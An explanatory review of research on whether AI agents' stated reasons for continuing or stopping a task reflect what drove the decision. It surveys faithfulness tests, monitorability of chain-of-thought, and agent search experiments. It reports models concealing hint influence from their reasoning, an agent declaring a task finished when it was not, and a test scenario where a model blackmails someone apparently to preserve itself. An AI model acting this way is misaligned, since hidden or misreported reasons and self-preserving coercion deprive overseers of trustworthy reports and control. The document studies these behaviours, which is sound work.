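# Whether AI agents' stated reasons for continuing or stopping reflect what drives them

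## What a faithful reason for continuing or stopping would be

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task step by step, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. At each step it makes a stop decision, which is whether to act again or end the task, and it often gives a reason. Researchers call the reason faithful if it describes what made the difference to the decision. But a reason can sound sensible and have little to do with what happened inside the model. Anyone who reads an agent's log to learn why it gave up, or why it kept spending money, needs to know whether the stated reason is faithful.

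Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, describe a run of this kind. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to answer a question that needs facts from two different articles, with at most eight actions. The experimenters had broken its search tool, so every query returned a paragraph belonging to some other question. The agent called each result irrelevant. At step 6 it recalled that a certain Barlow is in a band, and then it went on searching until the actions ran out. When the experimenters took the search tool away after five useless results, the same model got the same question right. (They chose the run by a fixed rule that required a correct forced answer, so it illustrates the behavior and does not measure how common it is.)

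Suppose the agent had explained each new query by writing that another search might help. That would almost always be true. Whether it would also have been the agent's reason depends first on which options the agent was choosing between, and then on what counts as a reason.

### How a run ends

The ordinary software around the model, the harness, sends it the task and the history so far. The model writes some reasoning and an action. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write a step as

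(τₜ, aₜ) ~ π(· | hₜ)

which means that at step t the model π draws a piece of reasoning τₜ and an action aₜ, given the history hₜ. "Draws" is literal: the same history can lead to a different action on a second try.

Nothing in the loop itself settles when to quit, so each harness needs a rule. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, went through the documentation of seventeen widely used agent frameworks to find theirs. The rules come in a few forms:

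- A reply without a tool call. In OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK the loop runs for as long as the model keeps calling tools, and the first reply that is only text ends it.
- A dedicated finish tool, which the model calls to hand in its answer. Hugging Face's smolagents and Google's ADK work this way.
- A status tag or set phrase in the model's text. The framework CAMEL breaks its loop when a message contains an agreed phrase announcing that the task is done.
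- A cap set by the harness. Semantic Kernel, from Microsoft, allows five rounds by default. Other frameworks keep a cap as a backstop behind one of the other rules.

In thirteen of the seventeen frameworks, the harness decides whether to continue or stop based on something the model produces. In three (LlamaIndex, Dify and Semantic Kernel), the harness makes the decision itself. Wang and colleagues left CrewAI unclassified because its documentation gives a cap but no rule for normal completion. They chose the frameworks for coverage, not at random, so the count shows that the practice is common but doesn't measure its market share.

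Some of these endings involve no decision by the agent, so a stated reason for stopping would have nothing to be faithful to. A run ends when it hits a cap or overflows the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, regardless of what the agent was about to do. Tongyi DeepResearch, one of six search agents that Liu and colleagues tested, ended 38% of its runs without an answer, overwhelmingly because of overflow.

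The no-tool-call rule causes a different problem, because an agent that pauses only to comment on its progress ends its turn. In a trial by Wang and colleagues, 45.5% of runs under that rule stalled because the agent wrote a comment when it should have acted. They also read the source code of OpenHands, a coding agent, which records any text reply without a tool call under the status "finished", although it has a separate status for being stuck. That status results from the harness's rule, so it isn't evidence that the agent thought it was done.

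### When the agent gives its reason

An agent may state its reason before it chooses, in its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before an answer or action). It may also state its reason in a closing report after ending the task, or in a self-report if someone asks later. For single questions, *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explain-then-predict, where the model writes its explanation first and can use it when answering, from predict-then-explain, where the model answers first and then has to write an explanation that fits the answer.

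Only text that exists before a choice can have influenced it. A closing report is written afterwards, though it may still correctly describe what drove the choice. Zhang and colleagues questioned their agents on scratch copies of the conversation, which they then discarded. They asked the agents to judge the latest result and to estimate the chances of success if they continued or answered now. Using copies keeps the questions from disturbing the run, but the answers come from a copy that has read a question the agent in the real run never saw. They therefore recorded judgment, belief and action separately, without assuming that one could stand in for another.

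When an agent runs in a loop, its comment on one decision can become a cause of the next, because what it writes about step 4 stays in the history it reads at step 5.

### True, good, plausible, faithful

Someone who approves of an agent's reason may mean that it is true, good, plausible or faithful. A reason is true if the fact it cites holds, and good if that fact, assuming it holds, justifies the choice. It is plausible if it sounds right to a reader, and faithful if it reflects what drove the choice. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with formalizing the difference between faithful and plausible explanations, and most later work relies on this distinction.

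A stated reason can be true, sound plausible, justify the action if true, or be faithful, and invented cases show that it can have any one of these properties without the other three. Suppose an agent searches again "because the question has eleven words". If the agent counted correctly, its reason is true, but it has none of the other properties. A second agent has made four searches and writes "after six searches I should see this through". Many readers would find this plausible, but the number is wrong and the effort already spent doesn't justify another search. A third repeats a query word for word and says that the tool gives different results each time. That sounds odd but would justify the repeat if it were true. In fact the tool doesn't do this, and the agent was only copying its own last step. A fourth stops because, it says, its shift is over, a sentence it read on a web page. The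 claim is false and implausible and wouldn't justify stopping, but the reason is faithful because the agent would have continued if it hadn't read that sentence.

Mixed cases are more likely to fool people. Suppose an agent ends a task on its last permitted action and explains that the results have been useless. The explanation is true and justifies stopping, but if the agent would have kept searching with ten more actions available, it stopped because of the limit and its stated reason is unfaithful. A false reason could also be faithful. In one real run that Wang and colleagues show, an agent on a simulated telecom help desk declares the task done with the customer's connection at 27.5 megabits per second, when the task required at least 200. If the agent had added that the connection was now fast enough, the statement would have been false but might still have been faithful, since the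 agent could have misjudged the figure and stopped for that reason.

Philosophers have long distinguished reasons that justify an act from reasons that explain it. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reasons explain an action only insofar as they cause it. Someone who has an excellent reason to leave a party may still leave because of something else. Readers of agent logs make a mistake when they conclude that a reason explains a choice just because it justifies the choice. Davidson's critics point to habits such as scratching an itch, which people notice during the act or afterwards, if at all. An agent might likewise send a fifth near-identical query without having considered anything that a stated reason could report.

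### The counterfactual definition

"Made the difference" has a fairly direct reading. Change the fact that the reason cites, leave the rest of the history as it was, and see whether the decision changes. Because the model draws its actions with some randomness, the thing to compare is a probability:

Δ = P(stop | h′) − P(stop | h)

Here h is the history at the moment of choice, and h′ is the same history with the cited fact changed. Suppose an agent keeps working "because two tests still fail". If it stops 4% of the time when the log shows the two failures and 90% of the time when the log shows every test passing, then Δ, the increase in the stopping rate, is 0.86 and the reason is highly faithful. If the rate rises only to 6%, Δ is 0.02 and something else is keeping the agent working. For a faithful reason to stop, Δ should be negative, because removing the cited fact should make stopping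 less likely.

A stated reason can be factually wrong and still be faithful, because the relevant fact is the one the history presents to the agent. Testing the reason by changing that fact requires changing every other mention of it in the history too. If the agent wrote "two tests fail" three steps earlier, correcting only the log produces a history that contradicts itself.

Δ can miss a real reason when either of two facts would have been enough for the decision. If an agent would stop because the tests pass, and would also stop because it has one action left, changing either fact alone doesn't change its decision, so a reason that influenced it scores zero. An agent could also look faithful by citing every fact available. Siegel and colleagues describe this problem in an earlier test, in which experimenters insert a word into a question and, if the word changes the model's answer, check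 whether the explanation mentions it. A model that repeats the whole question as its explanation always passes, even though the explanation doesn't show which words mattered. They instead measure the correlation corr(M, I), where I is 1 if the inserted word changed the answer and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the word. A score above zero requires explanations to mention the words that mattered more often than the words that did not. In an equivalent test for stop decisions, an agent would score well if it cited failing tests when they kept it going and omitted them when they didn't.

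*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a similar probability difference. It deletes from the model's internal activations the concepts that the written reasoning and the answer share, then measures how much the probability of the answer falls. A fall near zero gives little evidence that those concepts supported the answer. The stated reason may be a post-hoc rationalization, made up after or apart from the process that produced the decision.

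### Depending on the reasoning and describing the process

One can also keep the facts fixed and edit the reasoning the agent wrote before choosing. If r is the original reasoning and r′ is the edited version, the effect of the edit is P(stop | h, r′) − P(stop | h, r). A large difference shows causal faithfulness, meaning that the decision depends on the written reasoning. It doesn't show explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the text correctly describes the process behind the decision.

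Suppose a user remarks that short answers are annoying, and the remark causes the agent to start a long search. The agent writes that its sources conflict and it needs a third. If that sentence is deleted, the agent stops, so its decision to continue does depend on the written reason, but that reason omits the remark that led to the search. Conversely, a closing report that reads "I stopped because I had used my last action" can be completely accurate even though it had no effect on what the agent did.

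Tests that treat the chain of thought as a whole can reveal whether the reasoning mediates the answer or whether it omits influential information from the prompt, in the terms of *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026). *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) bases its distinction on which computation is involved. Editing the chain of thought probes the pass in which the model decides, whereas an explanation of an answer already fixed comes from another pass, which can have its own causes.

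*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind the output, roughly a simplified account that keeps the real causes. The components of this demanding standard are causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. The paper does not require strict completeness, since a text that leaves out much of the internal computation can still be informative. That seems right for stop decisions, because a supervisor wants to know which fact decided the matter and has little use for a full record of the computation.

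### When another step is worth taking

To say whether a reason is good, one needs a standard for the choice itself. The simplest is to continue only while the expected gain from the next step exceeds its cost:

p × V > c

where p is the chance that the next search finds the answer, V is what the answer is worth and c is the price of a search. In one of their conditions Zhang and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer and charged 0.05 per search. At those prices a 4% chance of success is worth 0.04, less than the search costs, so the agent should stop. Persistence does not rescue it. At a steady 4%, success takes 25 searches on average, which cost 1.25 for a prize of 1.

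In practice p, the chance that the next search succeeds, falls with each useless result. If half of all search tools work, and a working one has a 50% chance of finding the answer on each try, p is 25% at the start, 17% after one useless result, 10% after two, just under 6% after three and about 3% after four. The fourth search is still barely worth making, but the fifth is not. If a broken tool may recover, as some did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it makes sense to keep trying for longer.

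The agent may also be able to attempt an answer already, in which case the gain from continuing is only the improvement over answering now. After five consecutive results that they had judged useless, the three smallest models in that experiment were right 15–17% of the time when forced to answer immediately. When allowed to continue, they were right at most 7% of the time, largely because they kept searching until the budget ran out. The gain from continuing was therefore negative even without a penalty for searching, though this result applies to tools that stay broken after failing five times.

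A single run can be misleading because a model may find the right answer by luck and then lose it. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, therefore apply the idea to whole sets of questions. They define over-searching as continuing to search when accuracy across the set has almost stopped rising but resource use is still growing. For OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions leveled off at around seven searches, with search limits set as high as nineteen.

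At a 4% chance, then, "another search might help" is true. It may also be faithful, since an agent that learned the archive was empty might stop at once. But it is not a good reason to continue, because "might" is as true at 4% as at 40%. Liu and colleagues found long stretches of searching where this could apply. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, agents found some of the evidence early, then searched far longer than in successful runs without finding the rest. "I do not have the answer yet" is true at each of those steps and may well be what keeps the agent searching, but it omits how likely the next query is to find anything.

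## General experiments on whether models' explanations are faithful

Most experiments on faithfulness use single questions. A model receives a question, writes some reasoning and answers, and the experimenters change one thing to find out what the answer depended on. The same methods, and most of their pitfalls, also apply to an agent deciding whether to continue, though its situation is more complicated.

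### Planted cues

The best-known design adds a hint to the question:

1. Ask the question without the hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors (A).
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

If adding a hint to a prompt changes a model's answer but the model's explanation never mentions the hint, the explanation has omitted something that affected the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized this test in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one of their tasks, a model had to choose between two people in an ambiguous situation, given weak evidence about each. Some choices followed social stereotypes while the explanations cited the weak evidence. According to *The Case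 for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, such results rule out the simplest causal picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they answer. The six hints included a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and a leaked piece of grading code. The models often switched to the hinted option without mentioning the hint.

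Anthropic mistakenly stated in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that recent Claude models hardly used the hints any more. If models did stop using the hints, the test would yield nothing, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls the vanishing signal problem. *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (2026), a replication from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, ran the six hints on thirty models. All of them still followed hints, though less often when the hint pointed to a wrong answer. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most, and they rarely mentioned the hints.

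The replication also shows how easily the count can be distorted. In all thirty models, the reasoning was more likely to mention a followed hint and visibly rely on it when the hint was wrong than when it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or about 21 for mentions alone. Part of that gap arises because a model that missed a question the first time may simply get it right the second time, which looks like following a correct hint without mentioning it. When the experimenters dropped every question that a model got right in any of five tries without a hint, the gap fell to 19 points. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes more generally that a model giving the hinted answer doesn't establish that the hint caused it. The count also depends on the judge. Claude 3 Opus rated the same transcripts as much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and without labels known to be correct,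 nobody can tell which was right.

Suppose the cases are clean, and the hint really did move the answer without appearing in the text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this still isn't enough to call the text unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not break down into steps that a narrative could list. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found something that fits the objection. They took 40 exam questions on which a professor's hint made a wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely, and for each one a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the opening sentences of that text under the same question, now without the hint, and let the model finish it 100 times. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually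 climbed gradually. The hint had biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. (Hinted models wrote "Wait" 30% less often.)

A nearly exhausted budget might affect an agent in the same way, though this is a guess. It would make each search result look slightly less promising. If the agent then stopped and explained that "the results are not promising", it would be giving a real part of the cause but leaving out the budget's influence.

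Agents learn most of their facts from tools, and models seem to mention the influence of a cue less often when it arrives that way. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, gave 15 open-weight models questions along with information about the user's leanings, for example in politics. The same words appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's result. Among answers that followed the user's leaning, the share whose reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer was lower in every model when the information came through the tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. The share of all answers that followed the leaning without stating such a decision was also higher in every model when the information came through the tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning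 changed this second difference by at most 7 points.

This planted-cue result is more relevant to stop decisions than those with cues involving professors or answer keys, because the facts an agent cites when it stops, such as a failing test or an empty search result, nearly always come from tool output. However, the experimenters scripted the tool call, and adapting an opinion to a user is very different from ending a task.

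Models can also contradict themselves when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes argued coherently for "yes" both times.

### Edits to the reasoning

Other experiments keep the question the same and edit the model's written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or added a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) makes two harsher edits, replacing the whole text with an ellipsis or inserting an error that implies the opposite answer. If the answer doesn't change, it apparently did not depend on the text. These tests measure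 only causal faithfulness, meaning whether the text affects the answer, so text that does affect the answer can still misdescribe how the model reached it.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, brought the design to what the paper calls agents, although their task was to answer questions. A system built on GPT-4o first writes its reasoning and an answer a. A second model then rewrites the first step so that it contradicts the original, and the system continues from there to a new answer a*. A judge model rates the similarity S of the two answers between 0 and 1, and the score is

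φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

A φ near zero means that the answer barely changed even though the reasoning now began from the opposite claim. Khanzadeh counts such a case as a violation if the edit was strong enough. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the new first step denied that humans cause global warming, and the final answer was practically the same as before.

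The exact rates are weak evidence. The paper mentions 500 queries in one place and 30 audited traces in another, and those three percentages can't come from 30 traces because they require at least 40. The contrast between facts and arithmetic is plausible, since a model that remembers a fact doesn't need to derive it.

The meaning of the violations is less clear. A system that reads the false premise, recognizes it as false and drops it also scores as a violation, and Khanzadeh reports that the systems often did this. Rejecting a planted error does not show that a system's stated reasoning has no influence on its output.

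*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) shows that this worry is justified in at least one setting. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in written steps. For 204 + 443, it writes 204 + 400 = 604, then 604 + 40 = 644, then 644 + 3 = 647. They changed a digit in one of these steps and checked whether the next number reflected the change. It did so 39.3% of the time on average across the steps, which would usually be taken to mean that the model often wasn't using its own written sums.

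But when they let the model go on writing, it usually caught the error and corrected it in words. So they looked at its attention pattern, which governs how much the model draws on each earlier word. At the second addition, the model followed the altered digit in 21.1% of runs. When the experimenters forced it to use attention patterns from undisturbed runs, it followed the altered digit in 73.3%. With patterns from other runs that had an altered digit, the figure was 14.7%, so the forcing alone doesn't explain the rise. The model probably relies on the step as long as the step looks right, and uses other routes when it looks wrong. An edit can therefore make the written reasoning seem to matter less to the answer than it did before the edit. The experiment covers only one model doing easy sums, but changing a digit is also a much milder edit than reversing a premise about the climate.

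Models can work around an edit to their reasoning without being able to report it. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that models do only modestly better than chance at saying whether someone has altered their reasoning.

Some edits to a model's reasoning do change its decisions. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced only the reasoning text of models that choose movements from images, and their decisions changed drastically, even when the new text was plausible but wrong. Perhaps a model has no remembered answer to use when it picks a turn, whereas it has one for a question about global warming. If so, editing an agent's reasoning should change its decisions more easily when the task is unfamiliar.

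Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's influence without inserting text the model didn't write. They delete the sentence from the model's reasoning, let the model continue from that point many times, and select the runs in which the idea never comes back. They then compare how those runs end with how runs end when the sentence stays in place. In one scenario they tested, a model acting as an agent can blackmail someone, apparently to preserve itself. The model often writes in its reasoning that its survival comes first, but outcomes barely changed when that idea was removed and never reappeared. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence. They also tried inserting sentences against blackmail. Handwritten ones had almost no effect on average, whereas sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced itself cut the blackmail rate by up to 100%.

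Of the general experiments, this one comes closest to testing an agent's stated reason for an act, and its result counts against that reason. But self-preservation may still have played a part, because removing the sentence leaves the threat in the prompt, where it could affect the model even without a sentence about it. Testing this would require changing the threat itself.

### Changing a fact in the question

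Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, change facts of this kind systematically. Their opening example asks GPT-3.5 which of two people is better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A is an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and Candidate B is a 26-year-old woman who likes helping people and solves problems well. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. It cited traits and skills in 85% of its explanations and age in 62%, but never gender. They then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. If age and skills had determined the choice, the model would still have favored B. Instead, it chose A, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

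The full method goes through every concept in a question like this. A helper model lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The causal effect of a concept C in question x is

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D( P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

where Y is the model's answer, c′ runs over the alternative values of C, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they separate. The gender swap in the nursing example gives about 0.42. Alongside this stands the rate at which explanations present C as an influence, which for gender was zero. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two quantities across the concepts in a question. A statistical model pools similar concepts from different questions, because sampling enough answers for each edit would cost too much.

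When GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ambiguous questions about social groups, all three models' explanations hid the influence of safety measures, a pattern nobody had been looking for. On medical questions, the models made misleading claims about which evidence affected their answers. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, gave the most faithful explanations on the social questions.

This design is the closest to the probability difference Δ from the previous section. It tests the influence of the cited fact itself and can also reveal the influence of facts that no explanation cites. Its weakness is that rewriting a case can make it unrealistic. When Mayne and colleagues tried the method on breast cancer cases, it produced patients whose details were medically inconsistent. A model's response to an impossible patient is poor evidence of how it treats real ones. An agent's history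 is also harder to rewrite than a patient description, because it mentions the same fact many times.

### Whether an explanation helps predict the model

Mayne and colleagues set a different test, which requires neither a trick nor a rewritten question. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, someone who has read it should be better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case. They measure this as follows:

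1. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The experimenters pick another real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

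The score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A score of zero means the explanations don't improve predictions, and a negative score means they make predictions worse.

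Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. So the benefit can't come only from having a sensible argument to read. The model may have some access to its own process, or it may only have learned in training how it tends to behave. Mayne and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

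Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing the principle of taking no active measures, but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

These results are encouraging for explanations in general, but they don't settle much about any single explanation. The explanations removed a third of the predictor's errors on average, which leaves two thirds in place. An explanation can also improve predictions without giving the real cause. For example, an agent that stops because its budget is nearly spent could cite failed searches instead, if its searches always fail near that point. A reader would then predict its next stop correctly for as long as the failures and the low budget occurred together.

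### Reading a decision out of prose

Some apparent unfaithfulness comes from software misreading a model's reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) had language models play poker against each other and compared the move each one announced in its reasoning with the move it made. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found mismatches in 26.4% of the decisions it could read for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models had to put their decision on a separate labeled line, the rates were 0.7% and 1.8%.

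The program had misread the prose because players mention moves they then reject, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger". Agents' notes often do the same ("I could finish now, but one more search may help"), so a crude parser would wrongly report that agents said they would stop and then carried on.

The labeled lines also revealed a real fault one step earlier, in how the players applied the decision rule. Wang had them write down their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, the rule for comparing the two, and the decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the price at 16.7%. Under the rule it had just restated, it should have raised, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Misapplying the rule accounted for a third of Haiku's interpretable errors and 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's, and Haiku erred toward caution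 in 99.5% of its cases. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate of these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

So the announced move reliably predicted the actual move, but it was poor evidence of whether the written numbers had produced that move. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8's verbalized reasoning reflects its subsequent behavior well, but the poker results show that a model can do what it announced for reasons other than the ones it wrote down.

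### Tasks that require written reasoning

Against all these failures stands an argument that, for some tasks, the text has to contain real reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give its fullest statement. In premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence each time it produces a word. A longer chain of steps has to pass through words that it has already written.
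2. Some tasks need a longer chain than that.
3. Models learn from human language, and by default they use written words in a way people can understand.
4. So on those tasks, people can read some of the reasoning that the model depends on.

Korbak and colleagues claim only that models must write down some of their reasoning on hard tasks, because other reasoning may stay out of the text. They also distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A model may write down its reasons on easy tasks too, even though it doesn't need to.

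The evaluation organization METR tested the argument with a modified planted cue in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, plus a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from stating the answer outright to taking several steps to decode, and METR measured how well each model could decode each clue without writing anything.

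In 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not use without writing out its reasoning, METR found three in which the text plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the model decoding it. The clues that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model. This explains much of the difference between the two sets of results, because models write down the clues they have to work out but leave out those they can understand immediately.

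METR's standard was relaxed, however. A text passes even if the model claims that the numbers came to it in a dream, as long as it then does the clue's arithmetic correctly. Under the stricter rule that the text must acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues at all. *LLM CoTs Remain Monitorable*, a post on related experiments, points out that a model that fails to follow a complex cue silently may just be unable to, so the failure doesn't show whether the model is disposed to be open.

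OpenAI researchers reached a compatible result on a wider range of tasks. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested how well a second model can detect a property of a model's behavior, such as whether a hint influenced it, by reading the model's reasoning, actions or final answers. They multiplied the share of cases with the property that this monitor caught by the share of cases without it that the monitor cleared, so blind guessing scores 0.25. Monitors generally scored higher when the reasoning was longer, and reasoning alone was more informative than actions and final answers alone. Monitors did poorly when they saw only actions or short reasoning.

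Premise 2 is the most likely to weaken over time. Mayne and colleagues note that more capable models can do more in a single pass, which leaves fewer tasks that require writing.

### Whether the argument covers stop decisions

None of these experiments tested a stop decision, so the rest is inference.

Premise 1 holds for agents as it does for any other transformer. Premise 2 is the problem, because a stop decision is a choice between two options, and the facts that settle it are often as easy to take in as METR's trivial clues. An agent can use a fact like "all tests pass" or "one action left" without working anything out. If either fact tips the decision, the agent doesn't need to write it down and can give a different reason.

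Wang's poker experiment offers some indirect support. In one condition, the models had to name a move immediately, without reasoning first. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with a reference strategy in 53.1% of decisions without reasoning and 61.0% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 55.9% and 56.9%. Choosing between fold, check, call and raise is at least as complicated as choosing whether to take another step, yet without written reasoning Claude did only somewhat worse and Gemini hardly worse.

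Some decisions to stop do require reasoning. An agent might have to add up the resources used by eleven searches and compare the total with the value of an answer, or check a long list of requirements against a long log. If it consistently gets such decisions right when it writes out the calculation, and fails when it can't, then it is probably relying on what it writes. But an agent can also stop without doing the calculation, so the reasoning is necessary only for stopping at the right moment.

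The argument is a better reason to trust the rest of the log than to trust the stated reason for stopping. An agent usually has to write down a plan or an intermediate finding to carry it over many steps, so the log should be fairly good evidence of what the agent had found and was trying to do. It is weaker evidence of why the agent quit at step 9 when it could have gone on to step 12, particularly if the agent wrote only a sentence about that. If an agent stops at the same steps with its reasoning switched off, it did not need the reasoning to stop there. Its stated reason could still be accurate, but showing that would require changing the fact it cites and seeing whether the agent still stops.

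## Experiments that compare agents' judgments with when they stop

If an agent calls its search results useless, that judgment ought to bring it closer to stopping. Several experiments from 2026 test this by comparing what agents conclude from their results with when they stop. The most thorough is by Zhang and colleagues, who broke the search tool in the Claude Haiku 4.5 run described at the start.

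### A search tool that fails on purpose

Each question came with its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. The agent could search, look up a keyword or submit an answer. A failing tool returned paragraphs from another question's library, so the experimenters knew at every step whether a result could have helped.

The tool followed six different schedules, because an agent that always quit early would have seemed to have good judgment if the tool had always failed. It worked throughout in one schedule and failed throughout in another. In three others it recovered after one, two or three bad results, and in the last it failed from the third result on.

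In one-word answers on the scratch copies, every model whose judgments the experimenters recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of the models could also recognize useful results. Llama-3.1-8B, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 called a paragraph with a needed fact useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, though the older Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time. Search-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to search, called 89% of genuine results useless too.

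The agents' actions did not follow these judgments. On a tool that never recovered, this is how often they answered once they had judged five results in a row useless:

| Agent | Answered after five useless judgments |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 questions |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 284 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 |

That makes five of the seven agents at 7% or less. Search-R1 answered on 18%, and Claude Sonnet 5 did considerably better. Haiku could have gained a lot by stopping, since it got 114 of its 284 questions right when forced to answer at that point. (Its judgments come from a second run on the same questions.)

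A model might form such a judgment only because someone asks for it. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had another model label the judgments that the open models wrote unprompted in their next thought. When the agents stated a judgment, it agreed with their one-word answer 87–96% of the time. Yet after correctly describing five results in a row as useless, the agents almost always kept searching. At that point, Llama-3.1-8B answered on 1 of 266 questions, Qwen3-8B on 1 of 287 and Qwen3-32B on 16 of 252.

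### Telling evidence from the clock

An agent that stops more often late in a run than early may be responding to the number of useless results or only to the number of steps. When a tool fails from the start, these two counts rise together, so the stopping pattern can't show which one matters. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their first measure, which subtracted the stopping rate after one or two failed results from the rate after four or five. A simulated agent that responded only to the number of steps scored +0.50.

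Their better measure, the time-matched contrast, compares histories of the same length:

Δ = Σₜ wₜ [ P(answer | a, t) − P(answer | b, t) ]

Here t is the number of results so far, from three to six. In history a, the agent has judged every result useless. In history b, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are larger at steps where both kinds of history are common. The sum leaves out the last permitted action, when any agent has a reason to answer. (Unlike the counterfactual Δ in the first section, this one compares histories from different runs.)

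The table illustrates the two measures with three invented agents. It assumes equal numbers of both histories after three, four and five results. Each cell gives the share of agents that answer when every result was useless, followed by the share that answer when an earlier result was useful.

| Invented agent | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | Late minus early | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers after the fifth result | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | +0.50 | 0 |
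| Answers after five useless results in a row | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| Answers a fifth of the time once it has found something, otherwise never | 0% / 20% | 0% / 20% | 0% / 20% | 0 | −0.20 |

Unlike the late-minus-early score, Δ distinguishes the first two agents. The second agent follows its rule perfectly, but its Δ is only +0.33 because the two histories lead to different actions at just one of the three steps. A Δ of about a third in a real agent is therefore high.

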